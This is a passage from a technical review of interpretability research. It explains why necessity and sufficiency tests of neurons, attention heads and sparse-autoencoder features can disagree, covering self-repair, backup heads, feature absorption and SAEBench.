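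The researchers measured selectivity strictly, as a unit's lowest activation on any word containing a given letter minus its highest activation on any word without it. A score of 1 means complete separation over all 1,000 words.

| Training | Vocabulary | Units with a selectivity above 0.1 | Performance on new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | none | 81% correct |
| One word at a time | 300 | none | 100% correct |
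| Lists | 30 | none | very poor |
| Lists | 300 | 29 | nearly as good as on familiar words |

Another four units in the last network were less active for one letter than for all the others. One unit for the letter "i" had a selectivity of 0.99, so it was close to a perfect detector.

Bowers and colleagues attribute this to the "superposition catastrophe", in which distributed patterns become ambiguous when a network has to hold several of them at once. In the report's first table, the three distributed neurons represent a bird as (1, 1, 0), a boat as (1, 0, 1) and a bus as (0, 1, 1). If a neuron is on whenever either of two objects would turn it on, any two of these objects together produce (1, 1, 1), so nobody can tell which two they are. In the three localised neurons, a bird and a boat together produce (1, 1, 0), which is unambiguous. A network with a small vocabulary can handle ambiguous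 blends by choosing the most likely familiar words, but this fails on new words. With 300 words, too many combinations produce similar blends.

Longer training does not explain the result. When the researchers made the one-word task harder by cutting the hidden layer to 10 units, the network needed 10 million training trials but developed no units with a selectivity above 0.5. An earlier study, *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), also found that the number of localised codes grew with the number of words the network had to hold at once.

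This is compatible with the theory of superposition in larger networks, which has a similar name. Overlapping directions work well when concepts are rarely active together, but the list task makes many letters active together on almost every trial. Both lines of work suggest looking for localised units where a network often has to distinguish several things of the same kind at once.

Even here, a unit's selectivity did not reliably predict whether the network needed it. Removing one of the selective units made the network fail on 25% of the words containing its letter, on average, and on 1% or fewer of the other words. Removing the nearly perfect "i" unit caused no failures, but removing a second "i" unit, with a selectivity of only 0.42, made the network fail on every word containing "i". The second unit could have served as a backup for the first. But removing the only selective unit for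 "x" did no harm either, so the network probably had a distributed code for "x" as well.

### Small circuits of neurons in language models

Researchers often assume that superposition makes single neurons poor units for studying language models, and that learned features are better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind of unit, they looked for the smallest set that would pass both a keep-only test and a removal test, using averages as replacement values.

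About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, so the neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of learned features. Two changes from earlier comparisons account for this. Earlier work measured neurons after the next set of weights had mixed their activations together, where no operation treats each coordinate separately. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, as expected from the argument about alignment. Ranking the neurons with relevance patching instead of integrated gradients removed the remaining difference.

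On most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the activation of just one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. An automatic label described this neuron as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For the Dallas question, the researchers also selected 23 neurons in six groups, with labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

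These results are good evidence that neurons should be among the candidates, and that a comparison of learned features with neurons should use the neurons' own activations. They don't show that language models have localised codes. Even distinguishing singular from plural took about 200 neurons, and the full circuit for the Dallas question had 257, which Arora and colleagues consider too many for a person to interpret easily. The neurons in a small circuit can also serve other functions on other inputs. Superposition predicts this for rare concepts, and a test on one task cannot detect it.

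## Why the tests of necessity and sufficiency disagree

A unit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or the reverse, even if both tests are done correctly. The results depend on how later parts of the network combine the unit's activity with that of other units, and on whether those other units change when the tester intervenes.

### AND and OR arrangements

Suppose units A and B both feed a third unit, C, and only C directly affects the output. All three are active on photographs of birds and inactive on everything else. In an AND arrangement, C is active only if A and B both are. In an OR arrangement, either one is enough. The tester can remove a unit's activity while the network processes a photograph of a bird, or copy the unit's activity from that run into a run on a photograph of an empty lawn.

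| Intervention | AND arrangement | OR arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A alone or B alone | "bird" disappears | "bird" remains |
| Insert A alone or B alone | no effect | "bird" appears |
| Remove C | "bird" disappears | "bird" disappears |
| Insert C | "bird" appears | "bird" appears |

Removal finds all three units in the AND arrangement but only C in the OR arrangement, while insertion finds only C in the AND arrangement and all three in the OR arrangement. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND arrangements where one part depends on an earlier one, as in their "Nobel Peace" example, and OR arrangements where parts work in parallel.

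*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third arrangement, the ADDER, in which the inputs to C add up. To tell the three arrangements apart, the researchers search the same model twice, once by removal and once by insertion. They classify connections found only by removal as AND, those found only by insertion as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The two searches have to be equally strict, because a more lenient removal search would make some ADDER connections look like AND. In language models, OR arrangements typically joined several paths with the same function, while AND arrangements often joined paths with different functions needed for the task.

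OR arrangements also explain how a circuit can pass a keep-only test and still be incomplete. If a search leaves out B to keep the circuit small, A and C can still produce the label "bird" by themselves. But someone looking at that circuit would wrongly conclude that removing A from the full network would eliminate the label.

### A simple threshold

The same disagreement arises with any number of units. Suppose a hypothetical network outputs "bird" when the sum of several units' contributions exceeds a threshold t ≥ 0. Unit i contributes aᵢ ≥ 0 on every photograph of a bird and 0 on every other photograph. On a photograph of a bird, the contributions add up to S > t.

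Removing unit i from a run on a bird leaves a sum of S − aᵢ. The unit is necessary if this is no longer above the threshold:

S − aᵢ ≤ t

Inserting the unit's activity into a run on a photograph without a bird raises the sum from 0 to aᵢ. The unit is sufficient if this exceeds the threshold:

aᵢ > t

A unit passes both tests only if S − aᵢ ≤ t < aᵢ, so it must contribute more than all the other units combined. At most one unit can do that, and the threshold must also fall within that range. If two units contribute 3 and 1, the larger one passes both tests when t is 2, but it passes only the sufficiency test when t is 0.5 and only the necessity test when t is 3.5.

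| Units | Threshold t | Total S | Total after one removal | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Two units of 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | no | yes |
| Two units of 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | yes | no |
| Ten units of 1 | 5 | 10 | 9 | no | no |

The same two units, each contributing 2, form an OR arrangement when the threshold is 1 and an AND arrangement when it is 3. A unit's test results therefore depend partly on how much evidence later layers require. The ten units that each contribute 1 are a distributed code. Together they are the only basis for the label, but each fails both tests because it takes five removals to eliminate the label or six insertions to produce it.

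With n equal units, the number of removals needed to destroy the label and the number of insertions needed to create it add up to n + 1. If it takes m insertions to pass the threshold, the label disappears once only m − 1 units remain, which takes n − m + 1 removals. Raising the threshold therefore increases the number of insertions needed and reduces the number of removals needed by the same amount.

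If the tester measures the sum instead of the label, removing unit i lowers the sum by aᵢ and inserting it raises the sum by the same amount. The two tests therefore disagree in this model only because of the threshold, which is another reason to report a continuous score. In real networks they can disagree on a continuous score too, because the model leaves out negative contributions, nonzero baselines and interactions between units.

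### Negative contributions and nonzero baselines

The rule that only one unit can pass both tests can fail if even one unit has a negative contribution. Suppose three units contribute 2, 2 and −1.5 on birds, and the threshold is 1. The total is 2.5. Removing either unit that contributes 2 leaves 0.5, which is below the threshold, and inserting either one alone gives 2, which is above it. Each of those two units is therefore both necessary and sufficient.

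Removing more heads can also do less harm than removing fewer when some heads contribute negatively. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replaced the activity of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. This lowered the right name's lead by 3.68, less than when they replaced only the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task. That could not happen if every head contributed positively and the contributions added up.

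The threshold model also assumes that a unit contributes zero outside its category, so setting the unit to zero is the same as giving it the value it has on other inputs. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that without this assumption, the effects of patching and ablation do not bound each other. Suppose a unit contributes u to the score on the input under test and u′ on another input. Patching from the other input changes the score by u′ − u, while ablating the unit to zero changes it by −u. The patching effect therefore depends on how the unit's contribution differs between the two inputs, while the ablation effect depends on its absolute level on the input under test.

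Khemais constructs a case in which every patch changes the answer and no ablation does. In its smallest version, two units contribute to a total, and the answer is A if the total is above zero and B if it is below.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Input B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Input B, unit 1 patched from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
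| Input B, unit 1 at zero | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |
| Input A, unit 1 at zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | A |

Replacing unit 1 with its average over the two inputs, 0.25, does not change the answer to input B either, because it moves the total only to −0.25, half as far as patching does. The opposite disagreement is also possible. If a unit contributed −2 on both inputs, patching it would have no effect, but setting it to zero would raise the total for input B from −1 to 1, and the answer would become A.

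Unit 2 never changes in response to unit 1, so the network does not repair itself after losing a unit. A researcher who compared only the first patch and the ablations in this table might suspect that it does.

The theorem assumes that the parts' contributions add up and do not affect one another. Khemais tested this with 39 ablations on small language models trained for an artificial task. The more a removed part affected other parts, the worse the additive theory predicted the result (a rank correlation of −0.83). In 14 of the ablations, a cutoff seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but it did not hold in the other 25, so there is no known level of interaction below which the theory can be trusted.

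### Interactions between units

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure interactions directly. For the same unit and the same pair of inputs, they define

interaction = effect of removing the unit − effect of inserting it

Suppose the output is 1 when the network labels its input "bird" and 0 otherwise. A unit in an AND arrangement then has a removal effect of 1 and an insertion effect of 0, so its interaction is 1. In an OR arrangement, the interaction is −1. When contributions add up, the interaction is 0.

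The interaction provably disappears if the output responds linearly to changes in the unit and in the rest of the network. Otherwise, it tends to grow with the difference between the two inputs' activations, so the choice of inputs can determine whether the two tests agree. The table shows the rank correlation between removal effects and insertion effects across all attention heads in GPT-2 small.

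| Task and pair of inputs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | 0.996 |
| Choosing the right name, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Choosing the right name, less similar sentences | 0.509 |

For the less similar sentences, the correlation in the larger GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. The two tests agree when inputs are closely matched, but may not when they differ more.

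Neither ranking is reliable by itself. Removal gave low scores to heads that can take over from others. Insertion gave scores near zero to heads that detect repeated names, because those heads work only in combination with others.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Removing a unit in the threshold model leaves all the others unchanged, but in a real network, later components may respond to the altered input and make up for part of the damage.

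The best-known example involves the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads of this kind. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

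To distinguish this kind of compensation from an ordinary OR arrangement, researchers can remove the main heads while holding the backups at their original activity. If the backups' original activity were already enough, holding it fixed would make no difference. In GPT-2 small, holding it fixed lowered the lead by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups' activity accounted for part of the model's resilience.

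A backup can be even harder to detect if it is completely inactive until another unit fails. Suppose a main unit has the value 1 on birds and 0 otherwise, and a backup computes

backup = max(0, evidence for a bird − main unit)

If the evidence is also 1 on birds and 0 otherwise, the backup is always 0 in the intact network. Removing it or copying its natural activity into another run changes nothing, so it fails both tests, just as a unit with no role would. But when the main unit is removed, the backup rises to 1 on birds.

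Gong and colleagues therefore score each head by how much more its removal changes the output once the main heads are gone. This score ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they removed random sets of three heads, matched for damage, instead of the main heads, so the backups were specific to the main heads. The method has less support elsewhere. Its scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

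McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared the damage with the layer's direct contribution, which is how much its output alone raises the score of the model's preferred answer.

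For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the preferred answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed. The drop should have been at least as large, since later layers may also depend on the removed output. But after the removal, later attention layers contributed more, and later layers of neurons that normally lower the score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

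Heimersheim and Nanda find this reassuring, because the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice. That holds when the score is continuous and the layer is important. A smaller unit's remaining effect could easily be too small to distinguish from the effects of random controls, and the model's answer may not change at all.

### What causes self-repair

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Models can't learn it only from dropout, as was suggested early on, because McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout.

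Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time while several models processed ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score even rose after the removal. They identified two causes of self-repair.

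Normalisation is one reason the tests disagree. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, which amplifies everything that remains. Suppose a head contributes 1 point to a score of 10, and removing it multiplies the rest by 1.05. The score becomes 9 × 1.05 = 9.45, so it falls by 0.55 instead of 1. By a rough estimate, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Zero ablation can disturb the stream's length especially strongly, so a tester who uses it may be measuring this side effect.

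The other cause is that some neurons partly cancel what earlier components contribute. If a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net effect is 0.3x. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten most important for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

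Such cancellation also happens in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. This would reduce the damage from removing a component, but it cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without this mechanism.

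Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage at all. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the lead of the right answer. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of values on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 carries no information about truth, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

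contribution = baseline + slope × λ

A unit with a negative slope contributes less as λ increases. If its baseline is 0.5 and its slope is −1.5, it contributes −1 in the intact model and 0.5 when λ is 0. This 1.5-point increase looks like compensation, but the unit follows the same formula in both cases.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well. This roughly linear response is good evidence against a backup that switches on only when the core neurons fail. It might also explain why self-repair looks so noisy, since replacing a neuron with zero, an average or a random value corresponds to a different λ for each prompt.

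The main evidence comes from one task, and the straight line holds only within the neurons' normal range. But Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test there followed the same rule, all as counterweights. Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the backup heads were already contributing before any main heads were removed and contributed more as more were removed.

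The studies differ on how much normalisation matters. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to it, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons rather than whole heads, which may disturb the length of the residual stream less. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small, about 80% of the growth in the backup heads' importance remained, so normalisation was not the main cause there either.

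How researchers should describe the other units depends on which explanation is right. Calling a unit a backup suggests that it does nothing in normal operation, whereas a counterweight has an effect on every input.

### Scoring both properties on the same examples

Separate rates for necessity and sufficiency do not show how often a unit is both necessary and sufficient on the same example. If a unit is necessary on half the examples and sufficient on half, these could be the same examples or two different sets. A joint score counts the examples on which the unit passes both tests.

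Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, calculated such a score for Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. They showed it pictures of 50 national flags and asked for each country's capital. They repeated the questions with a plain grey image and kept only the examples that the model answered correctly with the flag and incorrectly without it.

The candidate was a group of directions associated with the country. To test necessity, the researchers replaced the activity along these directions with its value from the grey-image run and checked whether the answer became wrong. To test sufficiency, they copied the activity along the same directions from the flag run into the grey-image run and checked whether the answer became right.

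With 35 directions per country, the insertion recovered about 85% of the answers, but the directions were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of the examples. In another 70%, the activity along these directions was enough to produce the right capital, but the model could also name it without that activity. With at most 50 flags, 15% is about seven examples, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap between 85% and 15% is much too large to be due to chance.

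Huang and Wang suggest that other components also supported the original answers, as in an OR arrangement. Another of their experiments supports this. When they replaced the activity for one country with the activity for another, the model nearly always named the second country's capital, even with only five directions per country, so the directions strongly influence the answer. Suppose the directions contribute 3 points of evidence for Canada and other components contribute 1. Removing the 3 points leaves Canada ahead, but replacing them with 3 points for Australia puts Australia ahead.

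By contrast, inserting directions for the capital itself, which is one step closer to the answer, recovered nearly every answer. In most of the examples where these directions were necessary, they were also sufficient.

The researchers repeated the test with 25 country directions in nine models from three families. In all three families, necessity was lower in larger models. This could mean that larger models store the country in more places, or that the chosen directions capture less of it. If the directions captured less, sufficiency should fall too, and it did in the Qwen family. In the Gemma and DeepSeek families, sufficiency rose, so the better explanation there is that larger models store the country in more places.

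## Testing features learned by sparse autoencoders

A researcher who chooses a direction to represent a concept may choose a poor one. Sparse autoencoders should reduce this risk because they learn directions from the network's activations, without anyone specifying which concepts to look for. The features they learn need the same tests as neurons, and can also fail in ways caused by the autoencoder rather than the network.

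### The encoder, the decoder and the training objective

Let h be the list of a layer's activations on one input. The encoder computes a value for each learned feature:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, one per neuron, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The constants b and cᵢ are also learned. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its value:

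ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

loss = squared length of (h − ĥ) + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalises a poor approximation, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Each direction dᵢ must have length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the second term just by making the values smaller and the directions longer. A popular variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest values on each input. In both versions, each feature has encoder weights eᵢ, which determine when it fires, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which determines what it adds to the approximation.

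If a layer uses superposition, it has more concepts than neurons, but only a few concepts are present at once. A long list with few active entries should therefore describe the layer better than the neurons' activations do. In the earlier example of three concepts on two coordinates, concept 2 alone gives the point (−0.5, 0.866). A decoder with the right three directions can produce that point from the values (0, 1, 0), but also from (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and infinitely many others, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The first set of values adds up to 1 and the second to 2.5, so the penalty is lower for the first, which is the correct description.

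In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied this method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation records. They chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful search might find concepts that the model cannot read. In the same example, such a search could recover concepts 1 and 2 at full strength from the point (0.5, 0.866), although the next layer reads each at half strength.

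Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training a language model whose neurons rarely fire together, but single neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain why with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first concept, the model must split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the concepts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Because training reduces loss, it favors a neuron that responds to two concepts.

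### The Arabic-script feature

The best-documented test of a single learned feature examined feature 3450, from a dictionary of 4,096 features for that model. A dictionary is the full set of features that one autoencoder learns. Feature 3450 seemed to respond to text in Arabic script, whatever the language. Arabic script has its own blocks of character codes, so Bricken and colleagues could write a rule that scores any text by how much more likely that text is to appear in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole.

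Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. It makes up 25% of the tokens that barely activate the feature and 98% of those with an activation above 5. This share of activating tokens is the feature's precision, though the researchers call it "specificity", a term that usually means the true negative rate.

Feature 3450 has weaker recall. In a sample of text, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and feature 3134 fired on those instead. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, feature 3450 fires only on the last, and feature 3399 fires on the first. A small group of features therefore represents Arabic script, with 3450 dominant.

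Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation correlated with the script score at 0.74. If both were yes-or-no values, the correlation for such a rare category would be close to √(precision × recall), which would put recall at about 68%. This is a rough estimate because the activation varies in strength.

To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the layer's activations and ran the rest of the model. Setting the feature to zero is fairly safe here because it is already inactive on more than 99.8% of tokens. In their examples, removing the feature made Arabic tokens less likely, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. This shows that the feature helps the model predict Arabic script, but not that it is necessary, since the other Arabic features remained in place.

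They also gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model produced Arabic script instead of more numbers. This is quite a careful steering test because the value is within the feature's natural range, although the feature would never be so active in that context. The autoencoder learned only from activations, without access to the model's output, so these effects are independent evidence that the feature is more than a pattern in the text.

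The Arabic script feature does not correspond to any one neuron. Its direction gives 27 neurons an absolute weight of at least 0.1, and the three largest weights are all negative. The neuron whose activations match the feature best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Text is rarely in two languages at once, so languages are good candidates for overlapping directions. The code for Arabic script is thus spread across neurons but nearly localised in a single learned feature.

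Bricken and colleagues then trained a second language model from a different random start, and a new autoencoder for it. One of the new autoencoder's features had a correlation of 0.91 with feature 3450, so the result was not an accident of one training run.

The researchers acknowledge that this feature was an easy case. They picked categories that character codes can define, such as Hebrew script and DNA sequences, and a feature for fantasy games would be much harder to score. Even a clear rule can be wrong, as when their rule for DNA missed sequences with spaces or punctuation that the DNA feature caught. Some of the feature's apparent errors were therefore mistakes in the rule.

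### Feature splitting and absorption

The features that fill in for feature 3450 are an example of a wider problem called feature splitting. As a dictionary grows, several more specific features often replace one for a general concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using a category with an exact rule, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and used ready-made autoencoders for that model. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations and picked the feature whose encoder weights pointed in the direction most similar to the probe's.

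One dictionary had separate features for words beginning with "l" and words beginning with "L". This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because each feature has a clear description and a tester can easily treat the two as a pair.

In another dictionary, feature 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, and it fired on most words that begin with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell that word and the probe classified it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Anyone reading the examples that activate feature 1085 most strongly would think it represents only that word.

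Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But on "short" it is about five times as active as feature 6510 normally is, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Two ablations showed that the model relies on this:

- The researchers set each active feature to zero in turn and measured the score of the right letter minus the average score of the other 25. Removing feature 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other feature.
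- That effect might have come from the rest of what feature 1085 represents, such as the meaning of "short". So they took the part along the probe's direction out of the feature and removed only what was left. The effect disappeared.

The part along the probe's direction therefore encodes the first letter. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption because a specific feature encodes some of the information that a general feature would otherwise encode.

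Absorption can make a test of necessity misleading. The model may well use the same "starts with S" direction for every word, with the split into two features existing only in the autoencoder. Removing feature 6510 would leave the model able to spell "short", so a tester might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the network has a backup. Absorption may also explain the poor recall of some features that Tian and colleagues found, and perhaps the Arabic feature's failure on "al-".

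### Why the sparsity penalty causes absorption

To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four concepts whose directions were at right angles to each other, then trained an autoencoder with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made concept 1 occur only together with concept 0, as "short" occurs only together with "starts with S". The feature for concept 0 stopped firing whenever concept 1 was present, and the direction of the feature for concept 1 became a mixture of the two concepts' directions.

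The table shows the values of the two features when each concept has a strength of 1.

| Word | Solution | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | no absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| short | no absorption | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| snake | full absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| short | full absorption | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under full absorption, the direction of the "short" feature is the sum of the "short" and "starts with S" directions, so the decoder still reproduces the activations exactly. The approximation error is zero in both solutions, and only the penalty differs. Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1. If p is the share of inputs with both concepts and q the share with only the general one, the average sum of values is

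p(2 − δ) + q

which always falls as δ rises. The proof lets the "short" feature's direction grow longer than 1. If its length has to stay at 1, its value under full absorption must be √2, or 1.41, but this is still below 2, so absorption still reduces the loss.

Absorption can occur even when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. In a variant of the experiment, the specific concept occurred without the general one in 5% of cases. The general concept's feature activated at 1.00 when that concept occurred alone and at 0.67 when both occurred. A test that counts any activation above zero would miss this partial absorption, but one with a high enough threshold would show a loss of recall.

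To measure how common absorption is, the researchers looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which the letter's main features did not fire. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other feature had a much larger ablation effect than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other people had published, and it was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. The true rate is probably higher, because this count leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several features absorb the letter together. The method also cannot be used beyond layer 17 of the model, because attention heads have by then copied the letter to a later position, and removing it at the word's own position has little effect.

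Changing how many features can be active does not solve the problem. The letter features had high precision and low recall when few features were active, and low precision and high recall when many were. They did not match the linear probe at any setting.

### Comparison with supervised features

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested how well a whole dictionary, rather than a single feature, captures the information a model needs for a task. They used GPT-2 small and the sentences about John and Mary, describing each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name (which is the right answer), and which of the two comes first.

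Because they knew the attributes, they could build a dictionary without an autoencoder. The supervised feature for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences with that property, minus the average over all sentences. To reconstruct an activation, they added the overall average and the features for the sentence's three attribute values. This dictionary shows what is possible with three active features, so the model cannot be the reason an autoencoder does worse.

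They tested reconstructions in two ways, at several places in the model:

- For sufficiency, they replaced the activations h with the reconstruction ĥ. If ĥ contains what the model needs, the right name should keep its lead.
- For necessity, they replaced h with the average reconstruction plus the part that the dictionary leaves out, h − ĥ. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, this should do as much damage as replacing h with its average.

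The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. Autoencoders trained on the same kind of sentence did clearly worse, and those trained on ordinary web text did worst.

These tests treat the dictionary as a whole, so a dictionary could pass them even if each feature mixed several attributes. The researchers therefore also tried to change one attribute at a time, for example replacing "Mary" with another name, by removing some features and adding others. For each sentence, they searched for the features that brought the activations closest to those for a target sentence with the attribute changed. They then compared the model's answer with its answer when they inserted the target sentence's activations in full.

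| Dictionary | Features changed per edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | one removed, one added | the answers agreed more than 80% of the time |
| Autoencoder trained on the task's sentences | 2 to 6 | changed the order of the names, and the other name to a small extent |
| Autoencoder trained on web text | often 32 or more | a noticeable effect, but sometimes by replacing nearly the whole activation |

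(Edits to the repeated name were less informative, because the model's answer was often the same with or without them.)

The most worrying result came from a control in which the researchers trained some autoencoders with decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary autoencoders trained on the same sentences, as expected, but about as well as the autoencoders trained on web text. The random ones had the advantage of training on the task's own sentences, and the researchers hadn't tuned any of the autoencoders very thoroughly. Still, most published dictionaries learn from web text, and a tester shouldn't assume that such a dictionary gives better control over a particular task than random directions would.

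Its features can still be informative. Many of the features that fired on these sentences had high F1 scores for simple descriptions, such as a particular name in a particular position. In the autoencoders trained on the task, the model kept much of its performance when only features with an F1 score of at least 0.6 were kept, and lost much of it when those features were removed.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

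Makelov and colleagues also describe two ways a dictionary can lack a concept that the model uses. One is occlusion, in which a slightly stronger concept keeps the dictionary from learning a weaker one. For example, one attention head uses both the name that occurs once and the repeated name to decide where to attend, and removing either name changes the right answer's lead by about 0.5. Over a wide range of training settings, the autoencoders learned good features for many of the names that occur once, but for few of the repeated names.

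The supervised features for the repeated names were slightly weaker than the others, as measured by vector length. The more the researchers weakened the stronger features in the activations before training new autoencoders, the more features for repeated names the autoencoders learned. This is good evidence that a feature's relative strength affects whether an autoencoder learns it, at least in this head. Training rewards an autoencoder for reproducing large parts of the activations, which may not be the parts that matter most in the model's computation.

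Over-splitting occurs when an autoencoder divides a simple concept into many features with no clear meaning. The order of the names has only two values, so two features would be enough. The autoencoders often used ten or more, each active on a small set of sentences that shared the same order but nothing else obvious. Autoencoders trained from different random starts or on different data split the concept more similarly than expected by chance, so random variation in training was not the only cause.

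A simple model shows how this can happen. If the activations form two round clouds of points, one for each order, two features can mark the centres of the clouds but cannot reproduce each point's position within its cloud. An autoencoder with enough randomly placed features can do both, and the researchers found that it reaches a lower loss than the ideal pair. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that autoencoders similarly covered a circle of points with many narrow features, because this slightly reduced the loss. Autoencoders could also split the circles that represent days and months among many features. Features used to cover such a shape are unavailable for rarer concepts.

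If a concept is split across too many features, each one would have high precision and very low recall, and removing it would change almost nothing. Someone testing only one of these features could easily conclude that the model does not represent the order of the names.

### SAEBench and designs that reduce absorption

Most researchers judged early autoencoders by how well they reproduced activations with a given number of active features. An autoencoder could do this perfectly and still be useless, for example by having a separate feature for every possible input. *SAEBench* therefore scores autoencoders on eight measures. It covers more than 200 newly trained autoencoders of seven designs, with between 4,000 and 65,000 features. Better reproduction did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures, and on several of the tasks, simpler methods did better than any autoencoder.

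Two of the eight measures set small groups of features to zero, usually 20 at a time. One removes the features for an unwanted clue, such as gender when a classifier is meant to recognise professions, and checks whether the classifier improves. The other removes the features for one class and checks whether accuracy falls only for that class. Zeroing is a stricter test than steering, because changing a few important features may alter behaviour even when many others represent the same concept. Like Diera and Scherp's experiment, though, both measures test classifiers trained on the activations, not the language model's own output.

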